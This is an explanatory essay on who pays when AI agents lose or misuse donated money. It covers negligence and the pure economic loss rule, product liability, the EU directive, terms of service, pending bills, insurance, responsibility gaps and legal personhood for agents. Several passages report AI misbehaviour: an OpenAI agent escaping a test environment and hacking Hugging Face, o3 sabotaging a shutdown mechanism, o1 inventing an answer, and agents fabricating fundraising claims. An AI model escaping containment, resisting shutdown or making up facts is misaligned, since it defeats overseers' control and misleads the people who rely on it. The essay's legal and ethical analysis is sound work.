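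Lawyers call the £1,767 a pure economic loss, and American and English courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence claims. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule against businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of a Los Angeles suburb. Judges worry about making someone pay sums far out of proportion to a brief lapse, because the financial effects of a careless act can spread almost without limit, much further than the physical injuries it causes.

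The rule is a serious obstacle for the 40 donors. Even if the developer had carelessly failed to fix a flaw in the model that led the agent to accept forged emails as real, the donors would have lost only money. They never dealt with the developer and may not know which model the agent used. Most courts would probably dismiss their negligence claim before examining how carefully the developer had tested the model.

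The donors could reply that the reason for the rule doesn't apply to them, because they are 40 identifiable people who lost a definite sum, whereas a gas leak might harm an unknown number of businesses. The developer would answer that a million operators use the same model, and that a ruling for these 40 would allow claims from everyone who ever lost money because of those operators' agents. Both points are fair. A court that wanted to change the rule could start by allowing claims from people whose money was stolen, if the developer knew an agent would serve them. Until a court does that, donors have to rely on an exception to the rule.

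The main exceptions are contracts, fraud and fiduciary duties, along with some false statements made in business. The operator often falls under one of them, because a person who holds donated money has a duty to look after it, while the developer usually falls under none. The difference between the two comes mostly from this and has little to do with which of them could have prevented the loss.

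### The developer as manufacturer

The argument for making the developer pay is mainly about prevention.

1. Whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should bear its cost.
2. The developer trained the model that believed the email, and can test and correct it for every user at once.
3. A volunteer with a laptop cannot retrain the model or find out why it made the mistake.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, used similar reasoning in a model bill that would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) also presents liability as a financial reason to test a model and build protections before releasing it.

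The obvious objection is that the operator could have prevented this loss even more easily than the developer. The operator could have set a $200 payment limit in minutes, while the developer didn't know the hospice's bank details or how much money the agent controlled. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* argues that risks are easier to judge in specific applications, such as blenders, than in general technology, and that Congress should separate the liability of users from that of researchers. A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum similarly proposes that developers should not be held responsible when third parties misuse their tools.

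But having an agent pay a charity is not misuse, and more than one party can be at fault. Suppose the developer's tests had shown that the model failed to detect one in ten forged emails, and the developer still advertised it for paying invoices without disclosing this. The operator should have set a limit, but could hardly have guessed that the risk was so high. A court could divide the fault between them in percentages, as courts already do after road accidents. The prevention argument therefore justifies making the developer pay a share of the loss, though rarely all of it.

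Product liability seems to offer a way to claim that share. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, for example if a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An obvious alternative design would be an agent that requires human approval before paying a new account. Courts have only begun to decide whether an AI system is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a mother sued a chatbot's developer after her 14-year-old son's suicide and a judge let her product liability claim proceed.

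That case concerned a death. Product liability law generally covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, so the donors would face the same problem as in negligence. They could argue that the $1,800 was their property, but courts usually treat missing money as a financial loss unless it follows from physical damage.

### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It also requires courts to presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it will apply to products that reach the market after that date.

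The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property unless the claimant used it only for work, and loss of data unless the claimant used it for work at all. Its preamble states that a pure economic loss does not by itself create liability. Under the directive, a donor could therefore claim the cost of recovering family photographs that an agent erased, but not savings that it gave away. A charity could not claim for either loss, because only individuals can.

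Donors in some countries could turn to national law instead. French courts, for instance, have no general rule against compensating financial losses caused by carelessness. The European Commission also proposed a second directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What the terms of service shift to users

Unlike the donors, the operator has a contract with the developer, but it usually protects the developer. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for American consumers limited its liability to $100 or the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was more. An operator paying $20 a month could have recovered at most $240 of the $1,800, and only by proving that OpenAI had broken the contract. The terms offered the service "as is", which made a breach hard to prove.

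The same terms required business customers to indemnify OpenAI, or cover its costs if somebody else sued over how they used the service. If the 40 donors somehow won $1,800 from OpenAI, a company that ran the agent might have had to reimburse OpenAI. The donors never accepted the terms, so the $240 limit would not bind them. But without a contract they would need a claim in tort, where the financial-loss rule protects the developer.

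British law restricts such terms. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, and a trader can't exclude its duty to supply digital content of satisfactory quality. A hobbyist might therefore recover more than the stated limit. A company might also recover more under an older statute, unless the developer could show that the term was reasonable.

Several American proposals would also limit developers' ability to shift liability to others. According to a summary of the Future of Life Institute's model product liability bill, the bill would void contracts that move a developer's liability onto other businesses. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress consider limits on indemnities that let powerful developers avoid responsibility. These proposals would help a small company that builds a fundraising agent on someone else's model, but donors would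 benefit only if the law also gave them a claim against the developer.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

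The suit avoids the rule on financial losses by not asking for compensation. Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a wrong against the whole community, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Even if he wins, the case will not directly establish what a developer owes a donor. OpenAI itself ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the court also does not have to decide what a developer owes when someone else runs its model.

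California's suit against OpenAI could still help later plaintiffs by clarifying what a developer should foresee. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable". AB 316 leaves defendants free to dispute foreseeability. It is less clear whether AB 316 would stop OpenAI from blaming its agents in this case, because the law refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is the state.

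### Bills in Congress

The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican published an outline on 19 November 2026 and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

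The 40 donors are third parties, but it is uncertain whether an honest payment to an impostor counts as an action "against" them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) stresses greater dangers, such as hacking and threats to critical infrastructure and national security. It also mentions civil penalties, but these normally go to the government. To help donors, the final legislation would have to cover small financial losses and let the people who suffered them sue.

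Other proposals raise the same question. Wu (2026) reported in October, in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by agents. The *AI LEAD Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a bill that has not become law, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. It has a section on developers' liability for "harm to business or consumer", but the hospice donors might not count as consumers, since they bought nothing. The Future of Life Institute has drafted a bill that would make developers pay without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophic harm.

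Congress could instead reduce companies' liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes proposals to give companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and greater transparency. Victims of physical harm could lose a great deal under such proposals, but donors would lose very little because they can rarely sue developers anyway. Donors might also benefit if the audits made agents harder to fool.

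### Platforms and payment firms

The case for making platforms and payment firms pay does not require them to have done anything wrong.

1. They can delay or refuse a payment, and can sometimes reverse it.
2. They can see warning signs that a single operator can't, such as five charities' payments all going to one new account.
3. They have so many customers that they can spread a loss thinly.
4. A loss should fall on those who can stop it or spread it.

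Spreading losses across many appeals can be very cheap. If one in 500 appeals like the hospice's lost $1,800, covering every such loss would cost $3.60 per appeal, or 9 cents per donor. Most donors would probably accept that charge if they knew about it.

A bank would object that it received a valid instruction from its customer's own software and had no reason to doubt it. If it had to pay for such mistakes, it might block agents altogether, as JPMorgan Chase did with card purchases, or pass the cost on to customers who never use one. Operators would also have less reason to set payment limits. Congress may also stop large platforms from refusing agents. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would require them to admit agents that their users have authorised, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). It would be unfair to make a platform pay for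 the mistakes of an agent it could not refuse.

Britain has shown that a limited version can work. Since October 2024, its payment firms have had to reimburse most people, and small charities, who are tricked by fraudsters into making domestic bank transfers. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. Grossly negligent customers can lose the right to a refund, which addresses much of the worry about careless operators. It is unclear whether a payment qualifies if the fraudster tricked only the customer's AI agent.

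American law requires much less of the bank that receives the money. In Studco Building Systems v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union (2025), scammers persuaded a manufacturer to send more than $550,000 to an account that wasn't its supplier's. A federal appeals court held that the credit union could rely on the account number because nobody there actually knew that the name didn't match. A receiving bank in the United States therefore has little legal reason to compare names, although this simple check would have exposed the hospice's impostor.

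### Who owes what for the $1,800

Suppose the operator is an unpaid volunteer in California who opened a separate bank account for the appeal and let the agent make transfers from it. The hospice knew about the appeal but had not asked for it. The account still holds $200.

| Party | What it could claim | What it could owe |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | A refund, if the platform offers one; otherwise, mainly that the operator complete their gifts | Nothing |
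| Hospice | $2,000 from the operator, including the $200 still in the account | Nothing |
| Operator | Up to $1,800 from an insurer, or a smaller sum under the contract with the developer | $2,000 to the hospice |
| Platform | Repayment from the operator of any refunds it makes | Usually nothing, unless it promised refunds or was holding the money |
| Developer | Perhaps an indemnity, if the operator were a business | Probably nothing to donors; a limited sum to the operator if it broke the contract |

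The hospice has the best claim, because the operator held the money on trust for its work. The donors have a weaker claim because they have already given the money away, and in many states only the attorney general can enforce a charitable gift. Once the remaining $200 reaches the hospice, each donor will have lost only $45. Filing a small claim in California costs at least $30, so few donors would sue even if they could.

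The donors would do better to ask the platform for a refund. GoFundMe, for example, offers refunds for up to a year when something goes wrong with an appeal. If the platform refunded all 40 donors, it could ask the operator for the $2,000. The hospice should then drop its claim, or the operator would pay for the same gifts twice.

The result changes if the hospice hired the operator. The donors have then paid the hospice's representative, so their gifts are complete, and the hospice has to recover the $1,800 from the operator. In Britain the regulator would also expect the hospice to answer for its contractor's AI.

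The answer changes even more if the money never reaches the operator's account. Suppose the agent copies a false payment link into its emails, and 36 donors pay $50 each straight to the impostor. The total loss is still $1,800, but the operator never held the money, so it had no trust to breach. The donors would have to sue for carelessness, and the rule on financial losses would count against them. Their best hope would be to dispute the card charges. Operators who never hold donations protect donors from one kind of loss but may owe them less if another kind occurs.

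### An operator who is anonymous or has no money

If nobody knows who ran the appeal, the hospice can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the platform or bank to identify the account holder. This will often work, since banks check their customers' identities, but a lawyer would cost far more than $1,800. The attorney general could investigate at public expense, though the office's other cases usually involve more money. If the agent kept the donations in a crypto wallet, there may be no account holder to identify.

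The developer and the payment firms are then the only parties anyone can find, which makes them attractive to sue. To hold them liable, the hospice would still need to prove a separate claim against them, for instance that the platform ignored an earlier complaint about the same appeal.

If another party is also liable, the amount the hospice recovers can depend on the rule for dividing the loss. Suppose a court finds the operator, which has no money, 70% at fault and the vendor of the fundraising software 30%. If each party owes only its own share, the hospice gets $540 from the vendor. Under joint and several liability, the hospice can collect the full $1,800 from the vendor, which can then try to recover $1,260 from the operator. California already applies joint and several liability to financial losses, and several of the proposals for AI would extend it to developers elsewhere.

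The rule is harsh on a vendor that made a small mistake, but the alternative leaves the hospice, which made none, with most of the loss. The AI LEAD Act would protect victims differently. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the company that deploys an AI system could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or out of reach. The hospice needs the reverse, because small appeals are much more likely to have a missing operator than a missing developer.

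An operator who can be identified may still be unable to pay. The hospice could win a judgment for $1,800 and wait years for the money. If the operator went bankrupt, the debt would probably be erased. The US Supreme Court held in Bullock v. BankChampaign (2013) that a debt arising from a trustee's failure to account for money survives bankruptcy only if the trustee knew the conduct was improper or was grossly reckless. Trusting an AI agent too much is unlikely to meet that standard. Companies can deliberately create the same problem by running each agent through a subsidiary with an empty bank account.

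The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that people who cannot pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it. An operator with $300 risks only $300, whether the agent controls $2,000 or $200,000. Stricter liability would not raise that amount, so it would not give the operator more reason to prevent a loss.

### Insurance and bonds

Insurance can pay for a loss when the operator has little money, but common policies are poorly suited to losses caused by AI agents. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage. Many American insurers use standard policy wording from the company Verisk, which in January 2026 added optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

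Crime insurance is closer to what the operator needs, since it can cover money that an employee sends to an impostor. But software isn't an employee, and an insurer could refuse to pay because the impostor didn't fool a person. A charity that lets an agent make payments should ask its insurer for written confirmation that the policy covers them. It should also check the deductible, because a policy with a $2,500 deductible would pay nothing towards an $1,800 loss.

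Specialised insurance is beginning to appear. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. An insurer could argue that this does not cover one bad transfer by an otherwise reliable agent. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices. Good pricing would give operators a reason to adopt safeguards, since an operator with a payment limit and a rule about new payees should pay less than one without them.

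With a bond, a company called a surety promises to pay people with valid claims, up to a fixed amount, and then recovers the money from the fundraiser. The $25,000 bond that California requires from commercial fundraisers would easily cover the hospice's loss. But the volunteer has no bond, because the requirement applies only to paid fundraisers. Even if the volunteer had one, the surety might dispute whether an honest mistake was the kind of misconduct it covered.

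Legislators could require a bond from anyone who lets an agent control other people's donations. Sureties often charge 1% to 3% of a bond's value a year, so a $25,000 bond would cost perhaps $250 to $750. That is reasonable for a company whose agents collect $1 million, but it would take 12.5% to 37.5% of a $2,000 appeal. A sensible rule would base the bond on the largest sum the agent can move before a person checks the transaction, and exempt operators whose donations go straight to a registered platform. The volunteer running the $2,000 appeal could avoid the cost by using such a platform, so that the agent never holds the money.

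## Whether the agent itself can be held to account

An agent's wallet may hold more money than the person who runs the agent has, and if nobody can find that person, the wallet may be all that's left to claim against. Holding the agent responsible for its own mistakes is most tempting when no human seems to deserve the blame.

Suppose a volunteer uses an agent to raise money for a hospice. She tells it to use only facts from the hospice's website and reads its first 20 messages, which are accurate. In its 31st message, the agent writes that the hospice will close its night ward on Friday unless it raises $3,000. The hospice has no such plan. The agent repeats the claim, and 24 people give $50 each before anyone notices that it is false.

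### The responsibility gap

The argument that nobody may be to blame for such a message dates from Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which considered machines that learn while they work. The argument has four steps.

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for something only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
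2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator answers for what the machine does when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour in use, so neither of them can predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for some of the harm it causes.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer built the elevator correctly, and making errors is part of how it learns. Matthias thinks society can't realistically give up such machines.

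A language model differs from the elevator because its developer usually stops training it before release, and the agent in the hospice appeal changes mainly through its notes. But nobody could have predicted the sentence about the night ward, so the third step still holds.

The first step is weaker, because people are often to blame for harm they couldn't predict in detail. A driver who sets off on bald tyres is to blame for skidding, even though he doesn't know which bend he will skid on. The volunteer couldn't foresee a false claim about the night ward, but she could easily have learned that agents make things up. Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind because it doesn't guarantee against a particular error, but knowing that errors are likely often makes it careless to go ahead. He accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without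 a proper warning, but treats that as a separate issue.

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) concludes that there are no responsibility gaps. Either the harm is blameless, or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. The same reasoning applies to an operator who knowingly lets an agent send messages she won't read.

A drawback of this reply is that it blames the volunteer for taking a risk, so another volunteer who took the same risk with an agent that happened to stay truthful deserves just as much blame. The donors may feel that $1,200 obtained by a falsehood calls for more than a finding that the first volunteer should have kept reading after message 20. But in ordinary accidents, too, people can suffer large losses because of someone's small fault.

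### Owing an answer without being to blame

Now suppose the volunteer approved every message, and a software fault added the sentence afterwards. She is hardly to blame, but Kiener would say that she still owes the donors an answer. His 2024 article, *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

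Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The parents can demand that the driver explain what happened and what care he took. His answer may be short, but he can't dismiss the death as bad luck that has nothing to do with him.

Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If we fail to do what we had reason to do, that reason persists as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who misses a promised trip to the beach should go tomorrow, or at least apologise. For the volunteer, the next best thing is fairly clearly to write to the 24 donors, correct the claim and help anyone who wants a refund. Kiener's argument supports explaining the error to donors more firmly than refunding them, because he accepts that people who took proper care can avoid blame and legal claims.

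Many people may have to answer for the same harm. In a crash involving a self-driving vehicle, Kiener lists software engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users among those who played a part. He thinks the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people, rather than the gap in responsibility that Matthias saw. Donors would find each person referring them to the next. The operator should normally answer first, because she has the agent's log and can question the software company herself.

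Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also rejects the gap. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) considers whether devices themselves could answer for a decision, which means giving reasons for it and is different from deserving punishment for it. He suggests designing some devices to recognise when people want an explanation and to respond, but concedes that machines can't be responsible in the full human sense.

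It would be useful if the hospice's agent could tell donors where it found the claim about the night ward. But an agent may invent its answer, as o1 did about its donors, so somebody would have to check the answer against the log.

### How blame disappears or lands on the wrong person

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and divides it into a problem of knowledge and a problem of control. When an agent handles money, the problem is often one of knowledge, because somebody is responsible but the donors can't find out who.

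In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, applies them to machine learning. All four could arise in the hospice case.

The first is "many hands". Suppose the agent took its claim from a 2019 article about a threatened closure, which the hospice had left on its website. The hospice, the volunteer, the model's developer and the company that sells the agent software all contributed, but none of them decided to tell donors that the ward would close on Friday.

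The software company might then blame a "bug", the second barrier, and point out that all language models make mistakes. Cooper and colleagues note that this excuse is more plausible for machine learning than for older software, because statistical systems are never perfectly accurate. But errors that once seemed inevitable can become negligent as tools improve. The excuse is weak here because an ordinary program could have held back any message with a deadline that nobody had approved.

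The volunteer might tell donors that the AI made it up. This is the third barrier, using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The comparison fits an agent less well because the agent chose the words and the recipients, but the volunteer still chose to give it an email account.

Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies own their products but disclaim responsibility for them in their terms of service, so the company could keep collecting the volunteer's subscription without owing the donors an explanation.

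Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some operators of automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. These operators protect the system instead, by absorbing the blame.

Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off pumps they needed. Managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks but had kept the reactor running. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

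The volunteer is in a similar position if the software hid the messages it had sent or added urgent deadlines by default. Her name is on the donation page, and donors may never have heard of the software company. But she chose the system herself and could have switched it off at any time. The comparison better fits a junior employee whose manager tells him to approve 300 messages a day. When a false one gets through, the log shows that he approved it but not that his manager set the workload.

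Before blaming the person nearest the agent, a charity's trustees should find out what that person could see and change at the time. Elish's warning is compatible with Kiener's view that the person owes an answer, since the employee may be best able to explain what happened even if his manager deserves most of the blame.

### What punishing an agent would require

A fine would deter an AI agent only if the agent had a lasting identity, so that it would still be around to pay, as well as assets of its own and a reason to care about losing them.

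In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law will have to give agents such incentives because humans can't monitor everything their agents do. They compare relying on human liability alone to a legal system that could punish Walmart when an employee commits murder but could never punish the employee. They reason that an agent needs money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so a capable one should try to avoid losing them, and they don't claim that agents are conscious or afraid.

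The hardest part is deciding which agent to punish. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty did. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. The same problem arises if a court fines the hospice's agent $500 and the operator then changes the agent.

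| Change to the agent | Who would owe the $500 | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| The operator copies it | The original, the copy or both | Little, if the copy can pursue the same goal with another wallet |
| The operator erases its notes | Presumably whatever agent now uses the wallet | None, unless someone tells the agent about the fine |
| The operator moves it to another model | The old model's successor, if the name and wallet stay the same | Uncertain, because the new model may respond differently |

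Claudius, Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, kept its name while running on three different Claude models. If money was owed for the metal cubes it bought for the shop, it makes more sense to treat the debt as the shop's than as any one model's.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them. In an experiment by Palisade Research, which Arbel and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. This is weak evidence about fines, because an agent might resist being shut down and still be careless with money.

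Claudius was careless in this way, handing out discounts despite its instructions to make a profit. Newer agents pursue profit more effectively, so a large enough fine might influence them more. Suppose a false deadline brings in an extra $400 and regulators catch one such claim in ten. The fine would have to exceed $4,000 to make lying unprofitable on average, but an agent with only $500 of its own can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $50.

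The money also has to be the agent's own. If a court took the $500 from the donations, it would be punishing the hospice.

### The case for making an agent a legal person

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It doesn't have to be human or conscious, as companies show. In 1992, the American law professor Lawrence Solum considered whether an AI could serve as a trustee, the role played by anyone who holds donations. One objection was that the AI couldn't compensate people if it mismanaged their money. Solum replied that it could be insured, as human trustees can.

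Shawn Bayern, another law professor, argued in 2015 that existing American company law might already give software most of what it needs. A person could form a limited liability company, write an agreement requiring the company to do whatever a program decides, and then leave, so that the program would control a company with no human members. Courts probably would not accept this, and many state laws dissolve a company after 90 days without members.

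Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which AI systems would run but identifiable people would own. Its managing agent would hold a secret digital key and could give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Every action signed with the key or one of those permissions would legally be the A-corp's own, so the company couldn't disown a message by blaming an AI copy that no longer exists.

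Fining the A-corp solves much of the identity problem, because the fine stays with the company when its operator copies the agent, erases its notes or changes the model. Arbel and colleagues also expect managing agents to protect the company's assets, and badly run A-corps to go out of business. That may be true in the long run, but a fundraising A-corp that fails could lose its donors' money.

### The case against

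Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that legal personhood for AI could shield people from liability. They could put an agent in charge of something risky, keep the benefits and leave victims to sue an agent with no assets. Governments have benefited from a similar arrangement. The International Tin Council, an organisation of states that supported the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's House of Lords held in 1989 that the council's member governments didn't have to pay its debts.

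Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so an A-corp's owners would normally lose only what they had invested. They argue that courts can still make owners pay if a company has too little capital or is a cover for fraud, and that people remain liable for their own negligence. These are good remedies for large losses, but if an A-corp with $100 loses $2,000 of donations, suing its owner would cost more than the missing money. Any law that allowed A-corps to hold donations should at least require them to have capital, insurance or a bond in proportion to what they hold.

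Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whom Arbel and colleagues cite, would go further and ban companies run by algorithms, because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime.

Lawmakers have so far shown more interest in ruling out legal personhood for AI than in granting it. Idaho ruled it out in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems personhood and prevent them from owning property or managing companies. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a status of "electronic person" for advanced robots, but concluded in 2020 that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

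A law that only denies personhood to AI wouldn't necessarily prevent an A-corp, because the company would be the legal person and the AI would only run it. The Ohio bill would be a much greater obstacle because it bans AI managers. Delaware already requires a corporation's directors to be human, but it has no such rule for managers of limited liability companies.

### Who owns Truth Terminal's money

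In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, an AI agent that had asked him for money on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, who is based in New Zealand, reviewed its posts before they went out. Andreessen described the payment as a grant with no conditions. That October, a stranger created a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus, which Truth Terminal promoted. People sent tokens to the agent's wallet, and its holdings were soon worth more than $1 million.

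Software can't own property in any of the legal systems discussed here, although people often describe this money as the agent's. Like a gift to a pet, a gift to Truth Terminal either fails, in which case the giver can ask for it back, or belongs to the human who accepted it. Andreessen attached no conditions, so the bitcoin most likely became Ayrey's.

Ayrey has since worked on moving the agent's affairs into a non-profit, the Truth Collective, which is meant to look after its assets until the law allows an AI to own them. The legal owner of each asset is therefore Ayrey or an organisation acting for the project, depending on what he has transferred. The blockchain doesn't show which of them owns an asset, because it shows only addresses. If a court wanted the money, it would order Ayrey or the organisation to hand it over.

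Truth Terminal comes closer than most agents to having what punishment requires, because people recognise its name and plenty of money is associated with it. It has also written about wanting money, but those posts don't show that it would behave differently to avoid a fine. Ayrey could retrain it, replace its model or stop it from posting, so anyone who wants to influence what it does would be better off influencing him.

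### Identifiers and registers that lead to a person

An identifier for an AI agent could work like a car's number plate, which helps the police find a speeding driver but doesn't make the car responsible. In Britain, the registered keeper must generally tell the police who was driving. In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for individual running copies of AI systems. Some companies already use narrower versions, such as the signatures that ChatGPT Agent adds to its web requests and Mastercard's registration of shopping agents.

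An identifier is useful to donors only if it leads to somebody who can answer them. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in 2025 for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, links each agent to a wallet address. The address can help show that the same agent made two transactions, but it doesn't identify the person who controls the wallet.

Registering a company as the operator can also fail to reveal who owns the company. As Arbel and colleagues point out, Delaware and Wyoming let people form limited liability companies without publicly naming the owners, and the federal government now exempts American companies from reporting their owners to the Treasury. An A-corp would have to disclose its owners, so the proposal would require more openness from companies run by AI than from most companies run by people.

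A voluntary register would mostly attract honest operators. Fraudsters could run an unregistered agent or copy another agent's identifier, although a digital signature makes copying harder. Arbel and colleagues note that creating a new copy of an AI is far easier than stealing a human identity. They expect that voluntary adoption won't be enough, and they discuss making A-corps compulsory.

For donations, a simpler rule would solve most of the problem. Fundraising platforms could refuse to publish an agent's appeal until they had verified a human or organisation as its operator, and show that name on the page. A hobbyist worried about harassment could ask the platform to keep their name private and forward complaints, as long as the platform would disclose the name to a regulator or court. Under this rule, the AI Village's pages would have named AI Digest next to "Claude Sonnet" and "claude.opus.46.model",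 and donors would have known where to send complaints.
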